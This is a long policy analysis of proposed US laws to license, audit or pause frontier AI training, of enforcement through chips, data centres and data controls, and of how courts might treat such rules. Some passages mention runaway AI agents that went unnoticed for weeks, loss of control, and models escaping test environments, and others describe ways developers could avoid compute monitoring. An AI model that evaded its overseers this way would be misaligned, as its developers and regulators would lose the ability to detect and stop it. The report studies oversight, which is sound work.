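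The prison term only loosely matches those in nuclear law, though the sponsors call it "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". Under the Atomic Energy Act, making a nuclear weapon illegally carries at least 25 years in prison, while running a reactor without a licence carries at most ten if the offender meant no harm to the country. A separate criminal statute does set a 20-year maximum, for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. The bill's licensing rules seem closer to nuclear law than its sentences do.

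### Tests, audits and emergency powers

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Republican senator Josh Hawley, comes closest to the Sanders bill in how early it applies. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) explains that Hawley's bill covers anyone who starts a training run above 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over whatever the department requested, including code, training data and the model's parameters. Companies that refused would face a fine of at least $1 million a day and could not release the model.

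This duty applies at the research stage, but it is not a permit requirement, because the company could train while the department tested. The bill would also require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, covering options such as licensing and hardware monitoring. The options for superintelligence would include "potential nationalization", according to the bill's text on Congress.wiki. The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee in September 2025.

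The most detailed text is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It copies much of California's approach and adds regular audits. At least every six months, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor, licensed by a centre in the Commerce Department, and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The auditor would judge whether the company was managing catastrophic risk well enough, which the draft defines as making sure a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk.

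A company that picks and pays its own auditor could look for a lenient one, as drug companies can with review boards. The draft deals with this better than the review board rules do. Auditors would have to prove their independence from the AI industry, and one that approved models with inadequate safeguards would lose its licence. But an auditor could only recommend corrective action, and the company would then have to describe the steps it had taken, "if any". The government could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day and ask a court to order compliance.

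The draft would improve on California's incident rule by counting any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not it caused an injury. Developers would normally have 15 days to report it. The draft covers only companies with more than $50 million in revenue the year before, so a rich laboratory with no sales would be even more fully exempt than in California. The transparency duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. A section on the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development could also affect the rules in California and New York.

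The July shutdown bill is narrower. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after the Hugging Face attack became public. The most powerful models would need a "kill switch", and the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control. This power is similar to the British power to halt a dangerous experiment on the spot. A company without a working switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored an order up to $20 million a day. The bill's effect on training would depend on rules that the government's cybersecurity agency would still have to write, including which models and incidents to cover.

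Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill on catastrophic risks. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing such risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The design requirement might influence training indirectly, but the power to block applies to release. By mid-September, the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

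Other bills would regulate AI development through security agencies or data centres. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, a law firm's analysis, describes a proposal by Senator Mark Warner that would force companies to give the NSA access to frontier models. In March, Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safety legislation.

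### Is a pause worth the cost?

Supporters of the Sanders bill argue that companies should not decide how much risk to impose on everyone else. Casar told reporters that letting an industry set its own limits "is not how this works in any other industry". His claim is too broad, because American companies can do a lot of genetic engineering without a government permit. It does hold for nuclear reactors and the most dangerous pathogens, so the argument depends on whether advanced AI belongs in the same category.

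Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. These statements deserve some weight because they go against the speakers' commercial interests, but a handful of employees who signed a statement don't show what the field as a whole thinks. Other critics of the industry think talk of catastrophe is a kind of hype that distracts from present harms.

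Opponents emphasise the benefits that a ban could delay or prevent. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower prices (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI. Specialised scientific models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins, have generally needed far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. But the pause would stop work on more capable general-purpose models, which scientists also increasingly use, and the bill sets no end date.

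The other main objection is that China would keep developing AI. A country that pauses alone is certain to lose part of its lead, but the risk falls only if the other country also slows down. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them. Sanders compares the problem to Ronald Reagan's nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union. That treaty bound both sides from the start, so it is a better precedent for negotiating with China than for pausing first.

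Even some AI safety campaigners want less than Sanders and Casar propose. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the shutdown bill but only gave Sanders and Casar "credit" for theirs, and called for "a more measured approach". An emergency power is easier to support because it places almost no burden on a company until something goes wrong, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem in time. OpenAI reportedly took nearly two weeks to notice its own runaway agents, and the government could hardly have ordered a shutdown before then.

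### After the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, which improved the bill's chances. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of the party's agenda "on day one". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also backs the bill. Wilkins notes that it is unclear whether more moderate Democrats will support it.

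Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto whatever passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and he describes its development as a race with China. A law requiring a permit to train AI therefore looks unlikely before his term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or many Republicans break with him.

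A law on audits, shutdowns or releases has a better chance of passing, because members of both parties have already backed one or are negotiating one. Such a law could still reach some training. The Hawley bill would impose duties when a large training run starts, without requiring a permit, and the Obernolte and Trahan draft would send auditors into companies before they release the models in question.

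## Could the same enforcement methods work on AI training?

Training a leading AI model takes a lot of equipment, which gives governments something to control. OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But the result is a file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it. For a regulator, training is therefore rather like uranium enrichment, but the finished model is more like cryptography.

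### Chips as the controlled material

Advanced AI chips are the nearest counterpart to enriched uranium because very few companies can make them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of the leading chips. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and three companies make most of the fast memory. If these firms cooperated, a government could record every new chip and its first buyer.

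*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that chips are much harder to track once companies have sold them. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025. Epoch AI estimates that, despite US export controls, smugglers had brought China computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about a third of China's total. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

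AI chips are least like uranium in how they are used. A private company has almost no innocent reason to hold weapons-grade uranium, but AI chips also run chatbots, recommend videos and model proteins. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A licence for every owner of AI chips would therefore burden many companies that will never train a leading model.

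The NRC can catch misuse of uranium by comparing stock with records, but inspectors can't do the same with AI chips, because training doesn't use them up. Counting the chips shows who has them, but not what they have been used to compute.

### Data centres as licensed facilities

The largest data centres, like nuclear reactors, are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's site at New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, at about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the city of San Diego's average use of about 800. Epoch AI finds such sites through satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and often estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. If a small research group can do this from outside, a government with inspectors and electricity records should be able to do it easily.

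Epoch AI says that data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find than larger ones, and that together they can use a significant amount of power. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* reports that the 13 large American sites in its public database held only about 15% of the world's AI computing power when the database launched.

Licensing a data centre would also reveal little about the work inside, because one centre can serve many customers and run many jobs at once. A cloud provider, which rents out chips over the internet, at least knows who is paying and for how many chips. Governments could require it to check its customers, as certified suppliers of synthetic DNA must. The law would have to make clear which responsibilities fell to the owner and which to the tenant. At Pirbright, the virus escaped even though two licence holders and a government department all knew that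 the drains were faulty.

Inspectors would need to monitor the hardware to find out what the chips are doing. Barnett describes a scheme that would move every large cluster of chips into monitored data centres and check that nobody was using them for a forbidden training run. Ideally, the monitoring would distinguish training from running finished models without exposing the company's secrets. If governments didn't trust this monitoring, they could demand to see every job the chips run, or have the chips switched off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. Switching the chips off is reliable but also stops all useful work.

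### Clearing the staff

Background checks would be fairly easy to apply to AI training. Few people can advance the most capable models, and any of them could do great damage if dishonest. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the examples of a company that fails to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, and another that lets a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm.

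Stealing a model would be worse in one respect than stealing a pathogen. According to Barnett, the parameters of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would not have to keep anything alive, and the company might not notice the theft because it would still have its own copy.

Clearance does not stop a dangerous project that the company itself has approved. Barnett suggests that officials also keep track of AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work. That would be far more intrusive than the select agent programme's checks, and researchers could move to a country that refused to take part. It would also become less effective as AI systems take over more of the research, since officials would be tracking only the human researchers.

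### Public money

Funding conditions seem to be the weakest method. NIH could influence universities because they depended on its grants, whereas the leading AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The threat of losing a government contract could stop a training run only if the contract were enormous.

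Conditions on grants would mostly bind university researchers, who can rarely afford to train a leading model. Public contracts could still help in narrower ways. For example, an agency that buys an AI system can insist on seeing the developer's test results, and a company that wants the business may find it easier to give every customer the same assurances.

### Permission to sell

The US government already seems to be using market access as an enforcement method. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, reported in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". A drug company knows roughly what evidence the FDA wants before it begins a trial, but an AI company that has to guess the criteria can't design its training to meet them. The power to block a release therefore influences research less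 than it could.

A more basic difference from drugs is that an AI company has less to lose if it is refused permission to release its product. A drug maker earns nothing from a drug that nobody may sell, but an AI company can use an unreleased model to write software or design the next model. The model also still exists after a refusal. The company could delete it, but Barnett argues that outsiders might never be able to confirm that no copies remained.

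### Company safety boards

The usual argument for review committees is that insiders know the work best, and an AI company's safety board does know more about its models than any official. But its members answer to the company whose work they judge, which is the usual weakness of such committees. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* claims that, within two years, all three top AI companies retreated from their own safety pledges or found ways around them. ARI wants binding rules, so it has a reason to put this strongly, but companies are free to rewrite voluntary promises.

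Managers cannot overrule a review board that rejects a study on human subjects. Lawmakers could give AI safety boards the same protection and require them to include members from outside the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention two other possibilities: independent auditors for the riskiest decisions and a chief risk officer who reports directly to the company's directors.

The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* proposes that the government license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards in AI models. Officials would define the results the auditors had to secure. The government would then need to recruit fewer experts itself, but the auditors would raise the same worry about leniency as commercial review boards do.

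### How many chips does a regulator have to find?

The control of chips and data centres is the most promising of these methods, and it depends on dangerous models needing a lot of chips. The number comes from a simple formula:

chips = training compute ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds of training)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the training run achieves in practice. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, utilisation is 40%, and the run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A run at California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP then needs about 32,000 chips. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, a developer could train an equally capable model two years later with a ninth of the computation, which would take about 3,600 chips over the same 90 days.

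The figures for both the chips and the rate of progress need updating. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and newer chips are considerably faster. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Texas site had the computing power of about 250,000 H100s from December 2025, and twice that by late May. If OpenAI trained Astra on the equivalent of 250,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, it would have passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days and reached about 8 × 10²⁶ in 90 days. The real run may have been shorter or longer, but the threshold is clearly no longer at the limit of what companies can do.

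Estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year, while one result in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is 60-fold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold, and Ho puts an 80% chance on the true figure being between twofold and fiftyfold.

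The table shows how these rates would change the example after two years. It assumes the same H100-class chips and 90-day run, with 1,000 watts per chip.

| Yearly cut in the computation needed | Computation for the same ability after two years | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 32 megawatts |
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 8,000 | 8 megawatts |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 3.6 megawatts |
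| Tenfold | 10²⁴ FLOP | 320 | 0.3 megawatts |
| Fiftyfold | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 13 | 13 kilowatts |

If Ho's best guess is right, the chips would cost about $11 million instead of $1.1 billion, at the H100's original price of $34,000 each. The run would also fall below both Europe's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and California's. Even the original 32 megawatts is well under the 100 megawatts below which Epoch AI has trouble finding data centres.

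These figures probably exaggerate what a small group could do. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, some of which developers produce with other AI models. Some improvements also seem to help most in very large runs. In one experiment, a modern design was about 6 times as efficient as an older one in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. A group with 320 chips might therefore benefit much less from recent progress than OpenAI.

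### A fixed threshold goes wrong in two ways

The computation needed for any given ability is falling, but the biggest companies keep using more. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more companies, including some well behind the leaders, but excludes developers who use less computation to reach the level of ability it originally corresponded to.

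Regulators could revise the threshold, but they would first have to decide what it was for. They should raise it about fivefold a year if they want to cover only the leading companies, but lower it, perhaps tenfold a year, if they want to cover every model that can help someone build a weapon. Proposals for international agreements show little consensus on a threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that only four set one. Those four would ban training above levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

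Training compute appealed to regulators because it roughly predicted how capable a model would be (Caputo 2025). It has become a poorer guide since companies found other ways to improve their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering, so it did better with more computing power at the time of use. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model.

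*Beyond Training* (2026) compares threshold rules, none of which counts the computation a model uses after training. The paper suggests that an ability which would take 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons for longer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the original training computation.

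Even measuring the computation used in training is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a company should count the computation it used to generate training data, or the part of a training run that failed and had to be restarted. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to choose whichever answer kept its total below the threshold.

Barnett partly answers the concern about computation at the time of use. If a model becomes dangerous only when it runs on thousands of chips, it will have to run in a large data centre that regulators are already watching. This answer works well for enormous jobs, but not for a model that is dangerous on a handful of chips.

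### Scattered chips and copied models

A developer could also avoid attention by spreading one training run over many sites that are each too small to need monitoring. Google and OpenAI have already split runs, training Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Those cases would pose little problem for a regulator, because it could add up the computation at known sites belonging to known companies.

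Barnett suggests limiting the memory in unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic that such a run would produce. The strictest proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate clusters of 16 or more H100s. That would cover many ordinary businesses and university departments, but not the 13 chips in the last row of the table.

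Copying a trained model is harder to control than scattering its training across many sites. A leading model may need 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett notes that only a few chips can run it. Once a developer publishes the model's parameters, a regulator would have to watch almost everyone with suitable hardware. The strongest models with published parameters, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best models whose developers keep the parameters private.

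An American permit system that held back a dangerous model for a year might achieve little, because a Chinese company could publish a similar model in the meantime. The gap between the leading developers and those behind them might widen if the leaders slowed down, since those behind can learn from the leaders' methods and train on their models' answers. Nobody knows by how much, so relying on this effect in a permit system would be a large gamble.

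Barnett replies more broadly that governments should act while the most capable models still need huge, visible clusters and the chips still come from a few factories. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but a government that only wanted to keep its options open could accept much of the argument. A register of new chips costs little compared with the chips themselves and would be very hard to reconstruct later.

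The full scheme would be much harder to carry out. To keep a training limit effective for more than a few months, Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict research into more efficient training. They would then face the same difficulties that the Atomic Energy Commission had with private discoveries, in a field where researchers need much less equipment than a centrifuge company.

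### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law should regulate the companies that build AI models rather than keep trying to identify dangerous models by their size. Their sample rule covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A covered company's duties would apply to its work as a whole. Similarly, NIH's rules apply to every recombinant DNA project at an institution that receives even one grant for such research.

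This would deal with several problems that a model threshold misses. The company would have to guard its algorithms and vet its staff, neither of which is a property of any model. It couldn't avoid the rules by running hundreds of small models together or by keeping a powerful model for its own use. Lawmakers would also no longer need to define a "new" model, which is hard when companies constantly adjust and combine old ones. Instead, a covered company could report regularly on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found and how it had looked for them.

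A spending test also suits research better than the revenue tests in California's law and the Obernolte and Trahan draft, because it would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell. The largest developers would almost certainly be covered. Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter is almost ten times the proposed annual limit, although part of that bill is for serving customers and would not count as research.

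One objection is that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan seem right to reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that such a trick would be obvious with only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are less confident about small developers. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a firm could spend $11 million on 320 chips and stay far below a $1 billion limit. They admit they have no very good answer to this. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and warn that strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty.

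Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal specifies whom to regulate but not how strictly. The duties could be as light as publishing safety information or as heavy as the licences, constant inspections and staff clearances of a nuclear power plant, so company-based rules are compatible with a permit system. They also mention a mixed test, in which a company that had trained even one model above 10²⁶ FLOP would come under rules for all its risky work. The compute threshold would then only have to identify the right companies, which it does much better than it measures danger.

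### Dangerous data, a closer match to select agents

What a model can do depends on its training data as well as on the amount of computation. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose controls on the small share of biological data that could help an AI model design a more dangerous pathogen. This is closer to the select agent programme than any rule on chips, because it would single out specific hazardous material and leave the rest of biology alone. They sort the data into five levels:

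| Level | Examples of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | No restrictions |
| 1 | Genetic sequences of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of who uses the data |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species or avoid detection | Users must also have accredited identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect humans spread, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval for each use, with work in a secure computing system |
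| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Screening in advance and the tightest security |

In the secure systems, scientists would bring their software to the data and could take away only results that had passed a check. They could not take away the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data. High-containment laboratories handle viruses in roughly the same way.

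Some early evidence suggests that withholding training data can limit what a model is able to do. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect complex organisms, and the model did badly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the people behind the proposal later trained it further on human viruses, and it became better at predicting their sequences and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The experiment supports controlling the data, but it also shows that anyone with the data and a published model can undo the developer's precaution.

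Bloomfield and colleagues took several lessons from older research rules. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, because NIH has often overseen research it also pays for. The rules would bind all scientists, whoever funded them. A researcher would classify the data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would examine the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. During a serious outbreak, the restrictions on data about that pathogen would lapse so laboratories could share it quickly.

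The proposal still depends on predicting an experiment's results. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing policies for asking scientists what an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce, yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same words. They expect the board to replace these definitions with precise lists of viruses, types of data and quantities. That would make the rules clearer, but the board would have to keep the lists up to date, which the select agent programme has found difficult.

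Data is also much easier to copy than a pathogen is to grow, and the controls would apply only to new data. Large collections of viral sequences are already public in databases such as GenBank. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model also needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do, which are expensive to produce and mostly don't exist yet. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If that approach keeps improving, the most useful data will have been public for years before the board first meets.

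Someone with a dangerous design would still need a laboratory to make it. The Belfer Center therefore proposes a federal licence for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, approval before purchase and a record of every later transfer. Together, the two proposals would let regulators intervene both before a model learns to design a weapon and before anyone can build it. They would do little about AI models that are good at hacking, because much of the code used to train a model to find security flaws is also used to train it to program.

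## Would US courts allow a permit requirement for AI training?

US courts would probably allow a permit requirement if Congress itself created it and tied it to large amounts of computation instead of to what a model might say. No court has ruled on such a law because none exists, so lawyers must reason from cases about encryption, junkyards, power plants and securities fraud. Mark and Scher (2025) make the fullest attempt in *Governing AI R&D*, and conclude that a government approval system could survive in court if Congress designs it carefully. Both work for organisations concerned about AI risk (Scher's is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), so the legal weaknesses they admit are especially worth noting.

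### Is training a model a form of speech?

An AI company would first argue that its code is speech protected by the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but federal export rules required a licence. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in 1999 that the rules unconstitutionally restrained source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so the ruling is not binding precedent. Still, engineers use code to explain ideas to each other, and Mark and Scher accept that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms.

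Some argue that a model's parameters, unlike source code, aren't something people read to learn what a colleague thinks. On this view, the parameters only instruct a machine.

The company could reply that people do read what the model writes. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the public has a right to receive information whatever its origin. If so, stopping a company from building the model also keeps the public from receiving the information it would produce. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983, and a company could say that a permit for using chips is similar. This comparison seems to be the best argument against a permit, because it would apply even to a rule that mentioned only hardware.

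The government would answer that training is conduct, and that it can regulate dangerous conduct even if that restricts some speech. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a protester who burned his draft card, because the law served an important purpose unrelated to his message. In 1986 it let officials close a bookshop where prostitution was taking place. Preventing a model from being stolen or escaping a test environment also has nothing to do with anyone's opinions.

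Recent decisions lean slightly towards the government. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but gave weight to Congress's judgement about national security. That May, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

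In March 2026 a federal court refused to block a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, says the court treated the summaries as commercial speech, which gets less protection, because they help customers choose a model. The law firm Jones Walker notes that the court found only that the challenger, xAI, was unlikely to win. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute has supported California. The court's reasoning would do less to support a permit requirement, since a company describing a future training run to an official isn't informing its customers.

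### When does a permit become a prior restraint?

If courts treat training as speech, a permit requirement would be a prior restraint. Mark and Scher distinguish direct bans on publication from licensing systems. A direct ban is almost always unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A licensing system can survive more easily if it has clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and if the government has to justify a refusal.

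Mark and Scher want developers to make a case for a model's safety before development begins. This puts the burden on the company, and they do not fully reconcile it with the last condition, that the government must justify a refusal. The Sanders and Casar bill could also conflict with the requirement for prompt decisions, because its initial pause has no end date.

The answer would depend largely on the criteria for granting a permit. If the government refuses a permit because a model might explain how to make a pathogen, a court may decide that the rule depends on the content of speech. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny by showing that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A rule based on the amount of computation or the security of the building would probably face only intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit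 between the rule and that interest.

Mark and Scher think the government could pass even the stricter test. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The comparison is only partly convincing because the Court stressed that people could still speak independently of those groups, whereas a permit law would restrict companies that have nothing to do with terrorists.

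Barnett's idea of restricting research into more efficient training would be much harder to defend, because it would probably mean banning publications. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power. The government can now cite the attack on Hugging Face, but a break-in at one company is far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb, which is what persuaded the judge in the *Progressive* case.

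Some plaintiffs are asking courts to restrict AI development without waiting for Congress. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a state court in September to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. In the motion, the attorney general argues that OpenAI has itself "asked the government to tie them to the mast". *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) describes a broader lawsuit filed by four groups in November. A court order against speech is the classic prior restraint, so these cases could force a judge to decide whether training is speech.

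European law explicitly protects research, so a scientist there does not have to argue that an experiment is a kind of speech. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research shall be "free of constraint", and Germany's constitution has a similar guarantee. But the Charter also allows limits that are set out in law and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A European court would therefore probably focus less on whether training is protected than on whether the permit went further than the danger justified. Germany's constitutional court upheld the country's strict genetic engineering law in 2010, despite its effects on research. In 1989, a court in Hesse halted a plant for making insulin with engineered bacteria because parliament had not yet passed a law allowing the technology.

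### Could inspectors arrive without a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace safety inspector asked to search an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm, and the owner turned him away because he had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with the owner, but it also made such warrants easy to get. An agency can get one without suspecting a violation if it shows that it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting every firm in an industry in turn.

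Closely regulated industries have less protection from warrantless searches. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless visits must be necessary, and the law must limit when, where and what inspectors can search.

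*Barlow's* is the closer precedent for an AI laboratory today. In 2015 the Court refused to treat hotels as closely regulated, and said it had recognised only four such industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. AI developers have no comparable history of regulation.

A permit law could change this quickly, however. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court said it would be absurd to exempt a dangerous new industry from warrantless inspections merely because its regulation was recent, and gave nuclear power as an example. In the 2015 decision, the Court also considered whether an industry poses a clear and significant risk to the public. An AI company that has publicly warned of catastrophe would find it hard to argue that its industry poses no such risk.

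Congress would gain little by testing whether courts would allow inspections without a warrant. A judge can issue a warrant without telling the company, so inspectors can still arrive by surprise. Permanent monitoring of a company's chips raises a harder question because neither case involved continuous inspection. Such monitoring would be easier to defend if the law specified what the equipment records and who may see the data.

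### Could an agency act without a new law?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that EPA's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the industry away from coal. Under the Court's major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides something of great economic or political importance. Two years later, in *Loper Bright*, the Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher point out that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a permit requirement for training would almost certainly count as a major question.

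The government's best argument under existing law rests on national security. The Defense Production Act lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence, and advanced chips are arguably scarce materials. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in 2025 that the major questions doctrine doesn't ordinarily apply to national security or foreign policy. But in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that an emergency powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, even though the case involved foreign affairs. Mark and Scher think the Act exists to secure supplies for the government and is a poor basis for stopping companies from using them. Nobody challenged President Biden's reporting rule before its repeal, so no court decided how far the Act's powers extend.

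In June 2026, the government tested another power by imposing export controls on Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department often sends such letters about chip exports to China, but had never issued one this broad about AI models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal basis plausible but doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

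Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A foreign user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's parameters or source code. The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, yet the order covered every foreign national. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

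A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to overturn the order, according to The Next Web (2026). The department lifted the controls later in June, so the court may never decide the question. Even if the government had won, it would not have gained the power to license training, because export law does not cover an American company whose American staff train a model for domestic use.

An express grant of authority from Congress would solve most of this problem. Congress would have to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but it could leave some technical details to the agency. The select agent law, for example, requires officials to consider factors such as how contagious an agent is and whether a treatment exists.

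The agency might still be too slow. Mark and Scher estimate that White House reviews of a draft and a final rule can take up to 90 days each, with another 30 to 60 days for public comment. That adds up to as much as 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, it roughly halves in 240 days. Getting permission to collect the same information from ten or more companies can take a further 208 days, plus about 60 days for a final review.

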